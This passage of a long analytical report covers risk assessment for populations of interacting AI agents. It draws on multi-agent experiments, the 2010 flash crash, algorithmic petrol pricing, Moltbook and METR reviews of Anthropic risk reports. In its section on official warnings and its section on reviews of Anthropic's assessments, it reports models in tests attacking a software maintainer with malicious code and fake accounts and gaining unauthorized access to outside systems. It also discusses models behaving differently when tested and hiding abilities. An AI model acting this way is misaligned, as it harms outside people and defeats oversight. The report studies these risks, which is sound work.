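where p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents that a success adds per existing member, and μ is the fraction of members lost during each attempt. Suppose that κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1. The group then grows only if p(N) is above 20%. If a group of ten succeeds 10% of the time and a group of 1,000 succeeds 30% of the time, the small group dies out and the large one grows, although the individual agents are equally capable.

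This is a toy model that isn't based on an experiment, and Crawley and Tanaka say it isn't meant to make precise predictions. It assumes, for example, that larger groups are no easier to detect. It still gives a clear reason why a safe result from a small population may not apply to a large one. In the experiments on conventions, larger populations became more predictable because chance mattered less, whereas in this model a larger population can do something that a smaller one can't.

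### Mixed models, tools and long tasks

A real marketplace would contain agents from many firms. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in pairs. Two agents independently classified a text, for example as sarcastic or literal. If they disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and then decided again. The paper scored influence from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift in the probability of an answer), and most scores were above 0.5.

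Testing the models alone did not reveal which would be easily persuaded. Google's Gemma 27B nearly always gave the same answer when asked about a text repeatedly, yet it was the most easily persuaded model in every task. Mixing models had no consistent effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 17–79% less open to persuasion by other models than by a copy of itself, while Llama 70B was 13–27% more open to persuasion by other models. If these effects are specific to each pair, a market with ten models has 100 combinations of speaker and listener to measure.

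El and colleagues also tested a larger mixed group, with 32 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their predictive model predicted the next opinion with 80–82% accuracy and the whole discussion with 67–70%, about as well as for groups running a single AI model. This is encouraging, but the researchers had again fitted the predictive model to recorded discussions. They did not show that anyone could have predicted the mixed group's behavior from tests of the two AI models alone.

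Even a single agent has trouble with long tasks. Song and Cai (2027), in *World Model Science*, followed agents through puzzles, customer-service tasks with software tools, and simulated household chores. At each step, they compared the state of the task implied by the agent's actions with the true state. An agent with an independent 1% chance of error at each step would make at least one error in 47% of 64-step tasks. Song and Cai found that errors came in clusters instead, and that longer tasks allowed larger clusters. A tester therefore can't predict how an agent will do on a long task by compounding its error rate from a short one. Agents also continued to take individually valid steps after losing track of the task as a whole, so checking each action separately could miss the problem.

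None of these experiments used tests of single agents to predict what a population of long-running agents with tools would do. Passaro and colleagues mention Emergence World, a continuously running environment in which dozens of agents created and maintained shared institutions. Watching such a population shows what can happen in it, but testing whether its behavior can be predicted also requires a forecast made beforehand.

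### Measuring how the error grows

These experiments suggest that the marketplace operator could measure single agents, forecast the behaviour of a simulated market, and then run that market with live agents to test the forecast. Repeating the test with more agents, more models and longer memories would show how quickly the forecast gets worse. Itkin came closest to doing this for the number of agents, with groups of 16 to 128, and found no consistent trend over three rounds. The design could not separate the effect of group size from other sources of error, so how quickly the error grows is still unknown.

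Suppose the real market will have 10,000 agents, and the operator forecasts a cascade in 3% of years regardless of the number of agents. Simulated markets have a cascade in 3.5% of years with 100 live agents and in 4.5% with 1,000. The forecast's error therefore triples, from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, when the number of agents grows tenfold. If it triples again, to 4.5 points, the true figure for 10,000 agents will be 7.5%. That is above the break-even point, so the operator should impose the cap. If the error had stayed at 0.5 points, the operator could have left trading uncapped.

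Two sizes give only a rough trend, and Crawley and Tanaka's theory shows how that trend could fail at a threshold. The test would also be expensive, because measuring a 3.5% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes more than 30,000 simulated years at each size. Stored responses would make the simulations much cheaper. But at least some of the runs need live agents, because stored responses can't reveal that the operator measured the agents in the wrong situations, which was the main cause of failure in Baumann and Starnini's experiment.

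The operator could also avoid relying on the trend by limiting the market to the largest size at which it has checked the forecast, and raising the limit as it tests larger markets. Crawley and Tanaka's similar proposal for agents in general, "population pacing", is to deploy larger populations gradually, in controlled conditions, and to repeat the measurements for each new generation of models.

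## What deployed systems of interacting machines have shown

Machines have traded, set prices and exchanged messages with one another outside laboratories for years. Nobody designed these systems as experiments, but their failures give the marketplace operator evidence that no simulation can.

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the best-known theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems with two features, defined in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means that a change in one part rapidly changes many others, so operators have little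 time to step in. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can also interact. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, causing part of the core to melt.

A market in which thousands of agents react to one another within seconds seems to have both features. If Perrow is right, the operator should expect a cascade eventually. But that doesn't settle whether to impose the cap, because cascades could come every twenty years or every two and a half.

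### Whether accidents are inevitable

Perrow's two features are also hard to measure. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that Perrow classified whole industries using loose definitions, and that the results fit the accident record poorly. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft in the most dangerous category, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He ranked mining fairly low, although it has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have partly inferred a system's complexity from how often it failed, and saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity".

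Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory probably can't be falsified. A clean record never rules out a future accident, and an analyst can draw the system's boundary so that a given failure does or doesn't count. Wolf (2002) tried to test the theory in *Normal accident theory validated* by studying 70 American oil refineries over five years, and found a statistically significant link between their reliability and the resources available to them. But resources are only a stand-in for coupling, so this is weak support for the theory as a whole.

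Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organizations that seemed to prove Perrow wrong. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control had good safety records despite obvious dangers. The researchers credited habits such as paying constant attention to small problems and letting experienced front-line staff make decisions. Roberts counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but hadn't. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any surviving organization would pass that test.

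They also argue that these systems were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Its record therefore fits Perrow's theory fairly well, and also shows that designers can choose how tightly to couple a system. The marketplace operator could similarly loosen the coupling by slowing the agents' reactions to one another. The operator can use the two features to find what to change in a design, but not to judge whether its risk model is good enough.

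Past cases allow a more direct check of what people could foresee, whether they could explain a failure afterwards, and how long that took.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within a few minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. No news explained either movement. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quotes the reconstruction by the country's two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

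At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought some of the contracts but held few for long. Their trades in this period totaled nearly 140,000 contracts, according to the regulators' report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The high volume made the fund's program sell faster, although longer-term buyers had arguably not yet bought up the contracts it had already sold.

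To see how this feedback works, suppose that other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute and the program aims to sell 9% of total volume. If nobody resells what it sells, its sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract it sells changes hands five more times, the extra volume roughly doubles its sales, to about 1,960. Above ten resales, 9% of the extra volume is more than the sale that caused it, so the program sells more every minute without limit. The program's designers could have tested it alone without seeing this, because the number of resales depends on the other traders.

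By 2:45:28, outstanding orders to buy the contract had fallen below 1% of their level that morning. The exchange paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. Some individual shares kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*).

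Two months before the crash, the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) had already warned that trading programs sometimes trade with each other, so one program's wrong price could affect another's strategy. But its examples were mistakes, such as a trader typing $4 billion instead of $4 million. In the regulators' account, the fund's program did what its owner had told it to do. An event tree that started from trading errors would therefore have left out this crash.

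### How the explanation changed

The regulators published a first report after twelve days. They had price quotes for over 7,800 securities at every millisecond of the day, yet Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) found the report, which offered six working hypotheses, unilluminating. The joint report that blamed the large sale in an already nervous market came out on 1 October (Schapiro and Gensler, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, 2010), nearly five months after a crash that had lasted minutes.

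In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) alleged another cause. It charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with "spoofing", which means placing orders while planning to cancel them. It alleged that Sarao's program had put almost $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours before the crash. According to the CFTC (2016), Sarao later admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash.

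That admission doesn't show that Sarao's orders were necessary for the crash. Aldrich and colleagues analyzed every order within ten price steps of the market, millisecond by millisecond, and thought it highly unlikely that the spoofing caused the crash. Sarao's orders were some way from the current price, and orders that far away had little or no relationship with later prices. The researchers found the regulators' original explanation sufficient, but they could not rule out that other firms' programs had reacted to Sarao's orders.

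The role of high-frequency traders is also disputed. A draft by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not start the crash but made it worse. The later version by Kirilenko and colleagues emphasizes that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Both findings can be true, because a trading pattern that is harmless on a normal day can do damage during a huge sale. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* offers suggestive evidence for another cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets aligned.

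More data did not settle what caused the 2010 Flash Crash, because nobody could rerun the day without the large sale or without Navinder Sarao's trading. Researchers also had no access to the trading programs' instructions. SIPRI cites the crash as a precedent for AI agents and attributes it to escalating interactions between high-frequency algorithms, which is more definite than the evidence allows.

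A regulator could act without knowing exactly who was to blame for the 2010 crash. In Aldrich and colleagues' simulation, the chance of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders that use up other people's orders to investors who trade on what shares are worth. A regulator could monitor that ratio and test limits on large automatic sales.

### Petrol prices in Germany

Pricing algorithms can do harm without causing a crash. Petrol stations in Germany must report their price changes to the competition authority, and software that sets prices automatically became widely available to them by mid-2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020) studied changes in the stations' margins, the gap between price and cost. They didn't know which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes.

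After stations adopted the pricing software, margins rose by about 9% on average at those with competitors nearby, but not at those without any. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, starting about a year later. The delay suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, although the researchers could not inspect the programs to check.

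Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke had warned of this harm in *Virtual Competition* (2016), before the software spread. Measuring it took about three years, and the exact mechanism is still uncertain. If the margin is eight cents a litre, a 28% increase in it adds about €1.10 to the price of 50 litres, which few drivers would notice. Testing one station's software would not have revealed the harm either, since it appeared only when both competitors had adopted such software.

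### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, written manifestos against humanity and apparently begun to invent a private language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the first two weeks to see how much of this came from the agents themselves.

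Agents on the forum normally woke on a timer every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of four, five and six hours scores about 0.2. Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and treated a score above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% appeared autonomous, 54.8% appeared to have had human prompting and the rest fell in between.

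Those percentages are uncertain because they cover fewer than one in five of the agents in the data, and because an agent might post irregularly if its computer was unreliable. Li also looked for signs of human involvement in promotional language and the profiles of the agents' owners, but neither was significantly linked to the timing. Li takes this to mean that the signs measure different things, but it could also mean that timing is a poor measure of human involvement. The best support for the timing measure comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall.

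The evidence against the most alarming stories is stronger. Li traced six viral phenomena to the first agents that posted about them, and none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, in a coordinated operation that almost disappeared after the platform intervened. Li also cites a 404 Media investigation that found people could post as any agent through the platform's unsecured database. This undermines the description in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) of a society with no human users in the loop.

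*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. Hostile early posts made later replies in the same thread more hostile, but agents rarely escalated disputes and usually dropped out instead. People may have steered many of these agents, so the findings describe the platform better than they describe autonomous agents.

The forum's security failure was a familiar one, and researchers explained it within days. Li's account of the viral posts took about two weeks. It is still unclear how far the agents' own decisions drove their actions, and *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concluded in November that this is difficult to tell from public records alone. The necessary records are missing, a problem that a marketplace operator could avoid by logging every instruction an owner gives an agent.

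### Official warnings and a test that went wrong

Financial authorities have published more warnings than findings about AI agents. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading models might all react the same way, or might learn that market stress is profitable and help to cause it. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data.

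The Financial Stability Board (FSB) called for safeguards in a June 2026 report, covered in PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). In August its chair, Bailey (2026), warned in the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* of a disorderly fall in markets and of risks from the most advanced AI. He called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" and asked firms to prepare for disruption that hits several of them at once, as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*. American and Canadian regulators have raised similar worries. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, lists high share prices, borrowing by small investors and weak cybersecurity. Regulators can list all of these risks without predicting how trading agents will interact.

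Martin connects the FSB's warning to tests at several organizations in which AI models acted against outside systems without permission. In one of them, in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This incident involved one model rather than a population, but the UK AI Security Institute could replay the scenario with changes, which investigators of the flash crash could not do. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Within about three months, it could therefore reject the explanation that the model had not known this.

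### What the record leaves out

Famous failures are a poor sample of how these systems behave. Crashes may be so rare that a few years without one are weak evidence of safety, and smaller failures may never become public. The Chicago Fed described a trading firm that went bankrupt in 16 seconds in 2003 after an employee switched on an algorithm, and said the firm took 47 minutes to notice. It added that many such firms are private and have no customers, so outsiders may never hear of their errors.

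Systems that behave as expected are rarely reported. Aldrich and colleagues compared the day of the flash crash with 9 August 2011, when the same exchange handled a record number of messages and traders were similarly nervous. Prices followed much the same path on the afternoon of 9 August, but without a sudden collapse. Anyone who studied only the crash might have blamed the heavy message traffic.

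Lists of possible harms have the opposite problem, because almost anything can be on one. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes an imagined disaster in 2028 that starts with a minor software bug. Agents move their owners' work to other cloud companies, whose agents mistake the rush for an attack, and power cuts and market chaos follow. If something similar happened, having it on a list would have been little use to an operator unless the list also identified a link to cut or a quantity to watch.

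### Unexplained incidents as a signal

Being able to explain an incident afterwards is a stricter test of people's understanding than having imagined it beforehand. The marketplace operator could therefore track the share of price swings above a certain size that its staff still cannot explain after, say, 30 days. A rising share would suggest that the risk model leaves out something important, even if none of the swings did much damage.

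The count needs a strict definition of "explained", and a replay is a better standard than an official report. The official report on the flash crash came out after five months, but the charges against Sarao reopened the case in 2015. In a replay, staff run the episode many times with the suspected cause and many times without it, since agents don't always act the same way. If the swing appears in 70 of 100 replays with the cause and in 10 of 100 without it, staff have useful evidence that the cause made the swing more likely.

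Such a count could supply part of what Ord and colleagues' formula needs, the chance that a model is unsound. In the earlier example, the model put the chance of a cascade at 0.1%, but it would be 20% if the model were unsound, and the operator began with a 10% chance of that. Suppose that staff with a sound model fail to explain 10% of incidents and staff with an unsound one fail to explain 30%. After 20 independent incidents, Bayes' rule gives these results:

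| Unexplained incidents out of 20 | Chance the model is unsound | Chance of a cascade |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 14% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 38% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 71% | 14% |

The cap becomes worthwhile at 6.7%, so a fifth unexplained incident would change the decision. Even if the model is sound, five or more would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The 10% and 30% figures are invented, and an operator would have to estimate them from its own earlier investigations. Incidents with a common cause should also count as one, or a single unexplained cause could change the decision by itself.

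This signal would have missed the German petrol stations, where margins rose without any incident to investigate. It is also easy to manipulate, because staff who expect a high count of unexplained incidents to trigger a cap have a reason to accept weak explanations, so someone outside the trading team should judge the replays. When an incident stays unexplained, the operator should first check whether the records were complete. If better logs would have explained the incident, as they might have on Moltbook, the operator should improve its logging. Incidents that remain unexplained despite full records and repeated replays are much stronger evidence against the model.

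## What assessors of AI agents say they can and cannot establish

An operator that doubts its own risk model can hire professional assessors, and several groups of them have recently published their methods and their doubts. These doubts are useful evidence because people who assess AI for a living have little reason to make the job sound impossible, though some may be too cautious because they fear being blamed for missing a disaster.

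### Testing agents that one organisation controls

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, started with the simplest case, in which one organisation controls every agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes six ways such a group of agents can fail even if each agent works well alone. For example, agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input, or agents may endorse mistakes they were supposed to catch.

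They recommend testing in four stages: a simplified simulation, an isolated copy of the real system, a small pilot with extra human supervision, and full deployment with monitoring. If one stage's results contradict those of the previous stage, testers should find out why before continuing. The pilot can be misleading because the supervisors may hide coordination problems that appear once the extra supervision ends.

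To estimate a probability with this method, the tester runs the simulation many times, records how often the simulated system fails, and multiplies that rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. If the simulated marketplace has a cascade in 2% of years, a safety factor of three gives 6%, just below the 6.7% at which the trading cap becomes worthwhile. A factor of four gives 8%, which is above it. Reid and colleagues say that the factor should reflect the tester's confidence in the simulation, but they offer no way to calculate it, so in this case the decision to impose the cap would depend on the tester's judgement.

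The safety factor does not help with failures too rare to appear in the simulation. If 100 simulated years pass without a cascade, the estimate is zero whatever the factor, even though 100 years without one proves little. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures by trying to cause them. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary trading. They leave each organisation to judge how severe failures are, and therefore how to rank them.

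### What changes when agents meet outsiders

A second report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), written for the Australian government, adds two harder settings. In one, agents from several organisations interact under shared rules, as on the marketplace. In the other, agents encounter unfamiliar agents on the open internet, and no single authority governs them all.

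Under shared rules, a participant can't test the whole system alone, because it can't inspect the other firms' agents or copy them into a test. Reid and colleagues suggest that the rules should require everyone to join tests in a shared environment. Otherwise, each firm has to invent plausible rivals to test against, and its results depend on how closely these resemble the real ones. The marketplace operator is better placed than its sellers because it could make joint testing a condition of entry.

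On the open internet, nobody can compel strangers to take part in tests, and some may behave well only while someone is testing them. A tester can prove that an agent has a dangerous ability with one example, but proving that it doesn't would require trying everything on an agent that may be hiding the ability. Test results also go out of date. In one of the report's examples, a booking agent passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents, and six months later it competes with dozens for scarce slots.

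Reid and colleagues also describe what organisations do when they can't assess a system. In conventional risk management, an assessor has to approve a complete list of activities, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. Many agents therefore never get past the experimental stage. Organisations usually respond by restricting what the agent can do enough for an ordinary assessment to cover it, which makes the agent less flexible. An operator that finds its risk too complex to assess can likewise simplify the system instead of improving the model.

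Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can hold an AI to account as they would an apprentice, which is a problem for the alternative of letting an agent earn trust over time as an apprentice would.

The 2026 report contains no probabilities or ranking, and its list of failures is deliberately selective. The same is true of *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) reviewed earlier research, worked through two imagined scenarios, an electricity grid and a welfare system, and identified 17 risks in seven categories. In the welfare scenario, one agent wrongly marks a claimant as high-risk, other agencies' agents pass the mark on, and it comes to be treated as official fact without anyone checking it.

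Darius and colleagues say their list is not comprehensive. They also developed a system of diagrams to show how agents interact, but the diagrams have no formal meaning yet, so nobody can use them to calculate how a system will behave. Still, a list can suggest what to measure. For example, a welfare agency could plant a false mark in a test system and count how many agents repeat it.

### Agreement that the risk is low

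METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, grades its claims in words instead of numbers. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It supports this with four lines of evidence, none of which it grades more strongly than "unlikely".

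Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they don't share a weakness. Suppose two of them each reduce a 50% chance of misalignment to 15%, and the other two each reduce it to 30%. If all four are independent, Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of misalignment of about 0.6%. If all four depend on the assumption that models behave the same in tests as elsewhere, the combined probability may be little better than 15%. That assumption is doubtful. METR (2026), in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, warned that models may notice when they are being tested, which would weaken the results.

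Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, not that safeguards or training had made them safe. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

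A search for incidents can miss some of them, as Anthropic's did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

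### Why the argument from limited capability expires

For a model to cause a catastrophe on its own initiative, it has to be able to, it has to try, and the safeguards have to fail:

P(catastrophe) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(not stopped, if able and trying)

The risk can't be greater than the chance that the model is able to cause the catastrophe. If that chance is one in 1,000, the risk is at most one in 1,000, even if the model would certainly try and the safeguards are useless. An assessor can then call the risk low without knowing anything about the model's goals.

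Suppose a later model has a 90% chance of having that capability. To keep the risk at one in 1,000 with safeguards that stop 90% of attempts, the assessor has to show that the chance of an attempt is below about 1.1%. The earlier assessment doesn't help with this, because it didn't require measuring the chance of an attempt.

A test can also stop ruling out a capability before models have it. This happens when the test is saturated, meaning that models pass nearly all of it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), most of the autonomy tests in Anthropic's February report were saturated. Anthropic's case that its models could not automate research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities.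 It still judged, partly from earlier trends, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though it still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

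An argument that relies on a model's limited capability can become invalid even if nobody trains a new model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that users can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools, restricted data or more computing time for each answer. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Goemans and colleagues add that many interacting systems may together be able to do things that nobody can predict by testing one model. Anyone who claims that a model's capability is limited should therefore state which tools and how much computing they assume, so that an operator can tell when the claim no longer applies.

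### Evidence that arrives late

The International AI Safety Report 2026, backed by more than 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks takes time to gather. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to those risks. The report also warns that pre-release tests often fail to show how a system will behave in real use.

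The value of waiting depends on how long the evidence stays valid. If a study of the marketplace takes a year and developers replace their agents every six months, the results will describe agents that are no longer in use. Waiting for the results makes sense only if they also hold for the new agents. The operator could check this by repeating a small part of the study on each generation.

### Whether to put a probability on catastrophe

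The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject numerical estimates of the largest risks in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers count similar past events, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from a theory of how asteroids move, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, but nobody can check how well forecasters predict events this rare.

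In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events) put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. An observer would need about 100 comparable centuries without an extinction to reject the 3% figure with 95% confidence.

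Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic state should justify restrictions with reasons that people who disagree can accept, and that a disputed guess is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across the whole range of risk estimates, including measures to build resilience.

One reply is that even rough estimates can rank options. If two rules cost the same and one reduces the risk by a fifth while the other reduces it by a tenth, the first is better whether the risk is 0.38% or 3%. But this ranking needs only an estimate of how well each rule works, which may be just as hard to get. The probability matters when the government decides whether to adopt either rule. If the better rule is worth its cost only when the risk is above 1%, the experts and the superforecasters will disagree about whether to adopt it.

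Another reply is that those who refuse to estimate a risk still act on an unstated estimate. A government that rejects the rule is betting that the risk is low, as is the operator that leaves trading uncapped. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still object to presenting a guess as a measurement.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Some researchers have tried to build the estimate from smaller parts, as nuclear engineers do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), split the route to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

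0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. Modest changes to the probability of each step have a large effect on the total. Lowering them all by ten percentage points gives 1.6%, and raising them all by ten points (with the last capped at 100%) gives about 13%. That eightfold range is about the same as the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. People who reviewed the argument for Carlsmith gave totals from far below 1% to more than 75%. Breaking the problem into steps showed where they disagreed, but they still didn't agree on a number.

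*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, describes a less precise method. Assessors use a checklist of an AI system's features to look for hazards, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and place the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands. They also record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement. The result is a ranking with rough probabilities, which could be enough for a decision if the whole probability band is on one side of the break-even point.

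The approach is most promising for harms that happen often. In 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI modelled AI-assisted cyberattacks, using test scores and experts' estimates for the stages of an attack. Attacks are frequent, so researchers can compare such estimates with events and correct them, which they cannot do with Carlsmith's total.

### Unmeasured risks and unmeasurable ones

Assessors may be unable to give a figure because they lack time or access, or because they know of no method that would produce one. Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, describes the second problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing that no settled method exists for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to seize control from humans. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well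 on those tests.

| Question | What the assessor lacks |
|---|---|
| How far does one false mark spread among welfare agents? | Someone to run the test |
| How do several firms' trading agents behave together? | Access to the other firms' agents |
| Is an agent hiding an ability that it could use later? | A method that can prove it isn't |
| Would a much more capable model try to escape control? | A method that people agree on |

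The operator can pay for the first kind of test if the answer is worth the cost, and can get the access for the second by changing its entry rules. Running more of the existing tests may add little on the last two questions. Cotra treats the problem as one that science could eventually solve, so the operator should check from time to time whether a method has appeared.

The operator can find out which kind of problem it has by asking the assessors to name a test, its price and the results that would change their advice. If they can, the risk just hasn't been measured. If they would disagree about what any result meant, more access won't settle the question. METR had far more access for its later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the confidential evidence still had several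 plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain how to combine it. Outside readers have less to go on, because Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

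## What resilience measures achieve and where they fail

Even if no test can show how often cascades will happen, the marketplace operator can still spend money on surviving them. Regulators and managers have tried this with banks, stock markets and fisheries, with mixed results.

### Two meanings of resilience

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes stability from resilience, which people often confuse. Stability is how quickly a system returns to its usual state after a disturbance and how little it fluctuates on the way. Resilience is how much disturbance a system can absorb and still persist.

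Holling's main example was the fir and spruce forest of eastern Canada. Six times since the early 1700s, an insect called the spruce budworm had multiplied after a run of dry years and killed most of the mature fir. Between outbreaks, the fir crowded out the spruce and birch, and each outbreak let those trees recover. The outbreaks made the forest very unstable but also very resilient, because they kept all the species in it.

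Fish in the North American Great Lakes showed the opposite combination. Holling recounts that boats took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for years until the populations suddenly crashed, and that the populations did not return to their old numbers even after fishing eased. He suggested that the lakes had protected these fish from swings in the weather, so their numbers were steady but they could not absorb a large shock.

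In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling called a quick return to normal "engineering resilience" and the capacity to absorb a shock "ecological resilience". A marketplace whose prices settle within an hour of every small shock has high engineering resilience, but it may have little ecological resilience if one large shock would drive its sellers away permanently. A market that loses half its agents in a crisis and continues under new rules has survived, although it never returned to normal.

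Ecological resilience is much harder to measure. Holling compared a system to a ball in a bowl with a gap in its rim. Resilience depends on the size of the bowl and the height of the gap's lowest point, and nobody can learn either by watching the ball roll near the bottom. Holling admitted that people would rarely know enough about a system to calculate them. An operator can build resilience without a forecast, but will therefore struggle to say how much it has built.

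The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied a similar idea to public policy after the Three Mile Island accident. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) contrasted anticipation, which tries to prevent harms, with resilience, which overcomes them after they occur. The possible harms are endless, so a society that tries to prevent them all will use up the resources it needs to deal with the ones it misses. Wildavsky wanted a balance between the two. For energy, that meant guarding against the most likely and worst dangers and keeping several sources of power in case something else went wrong.

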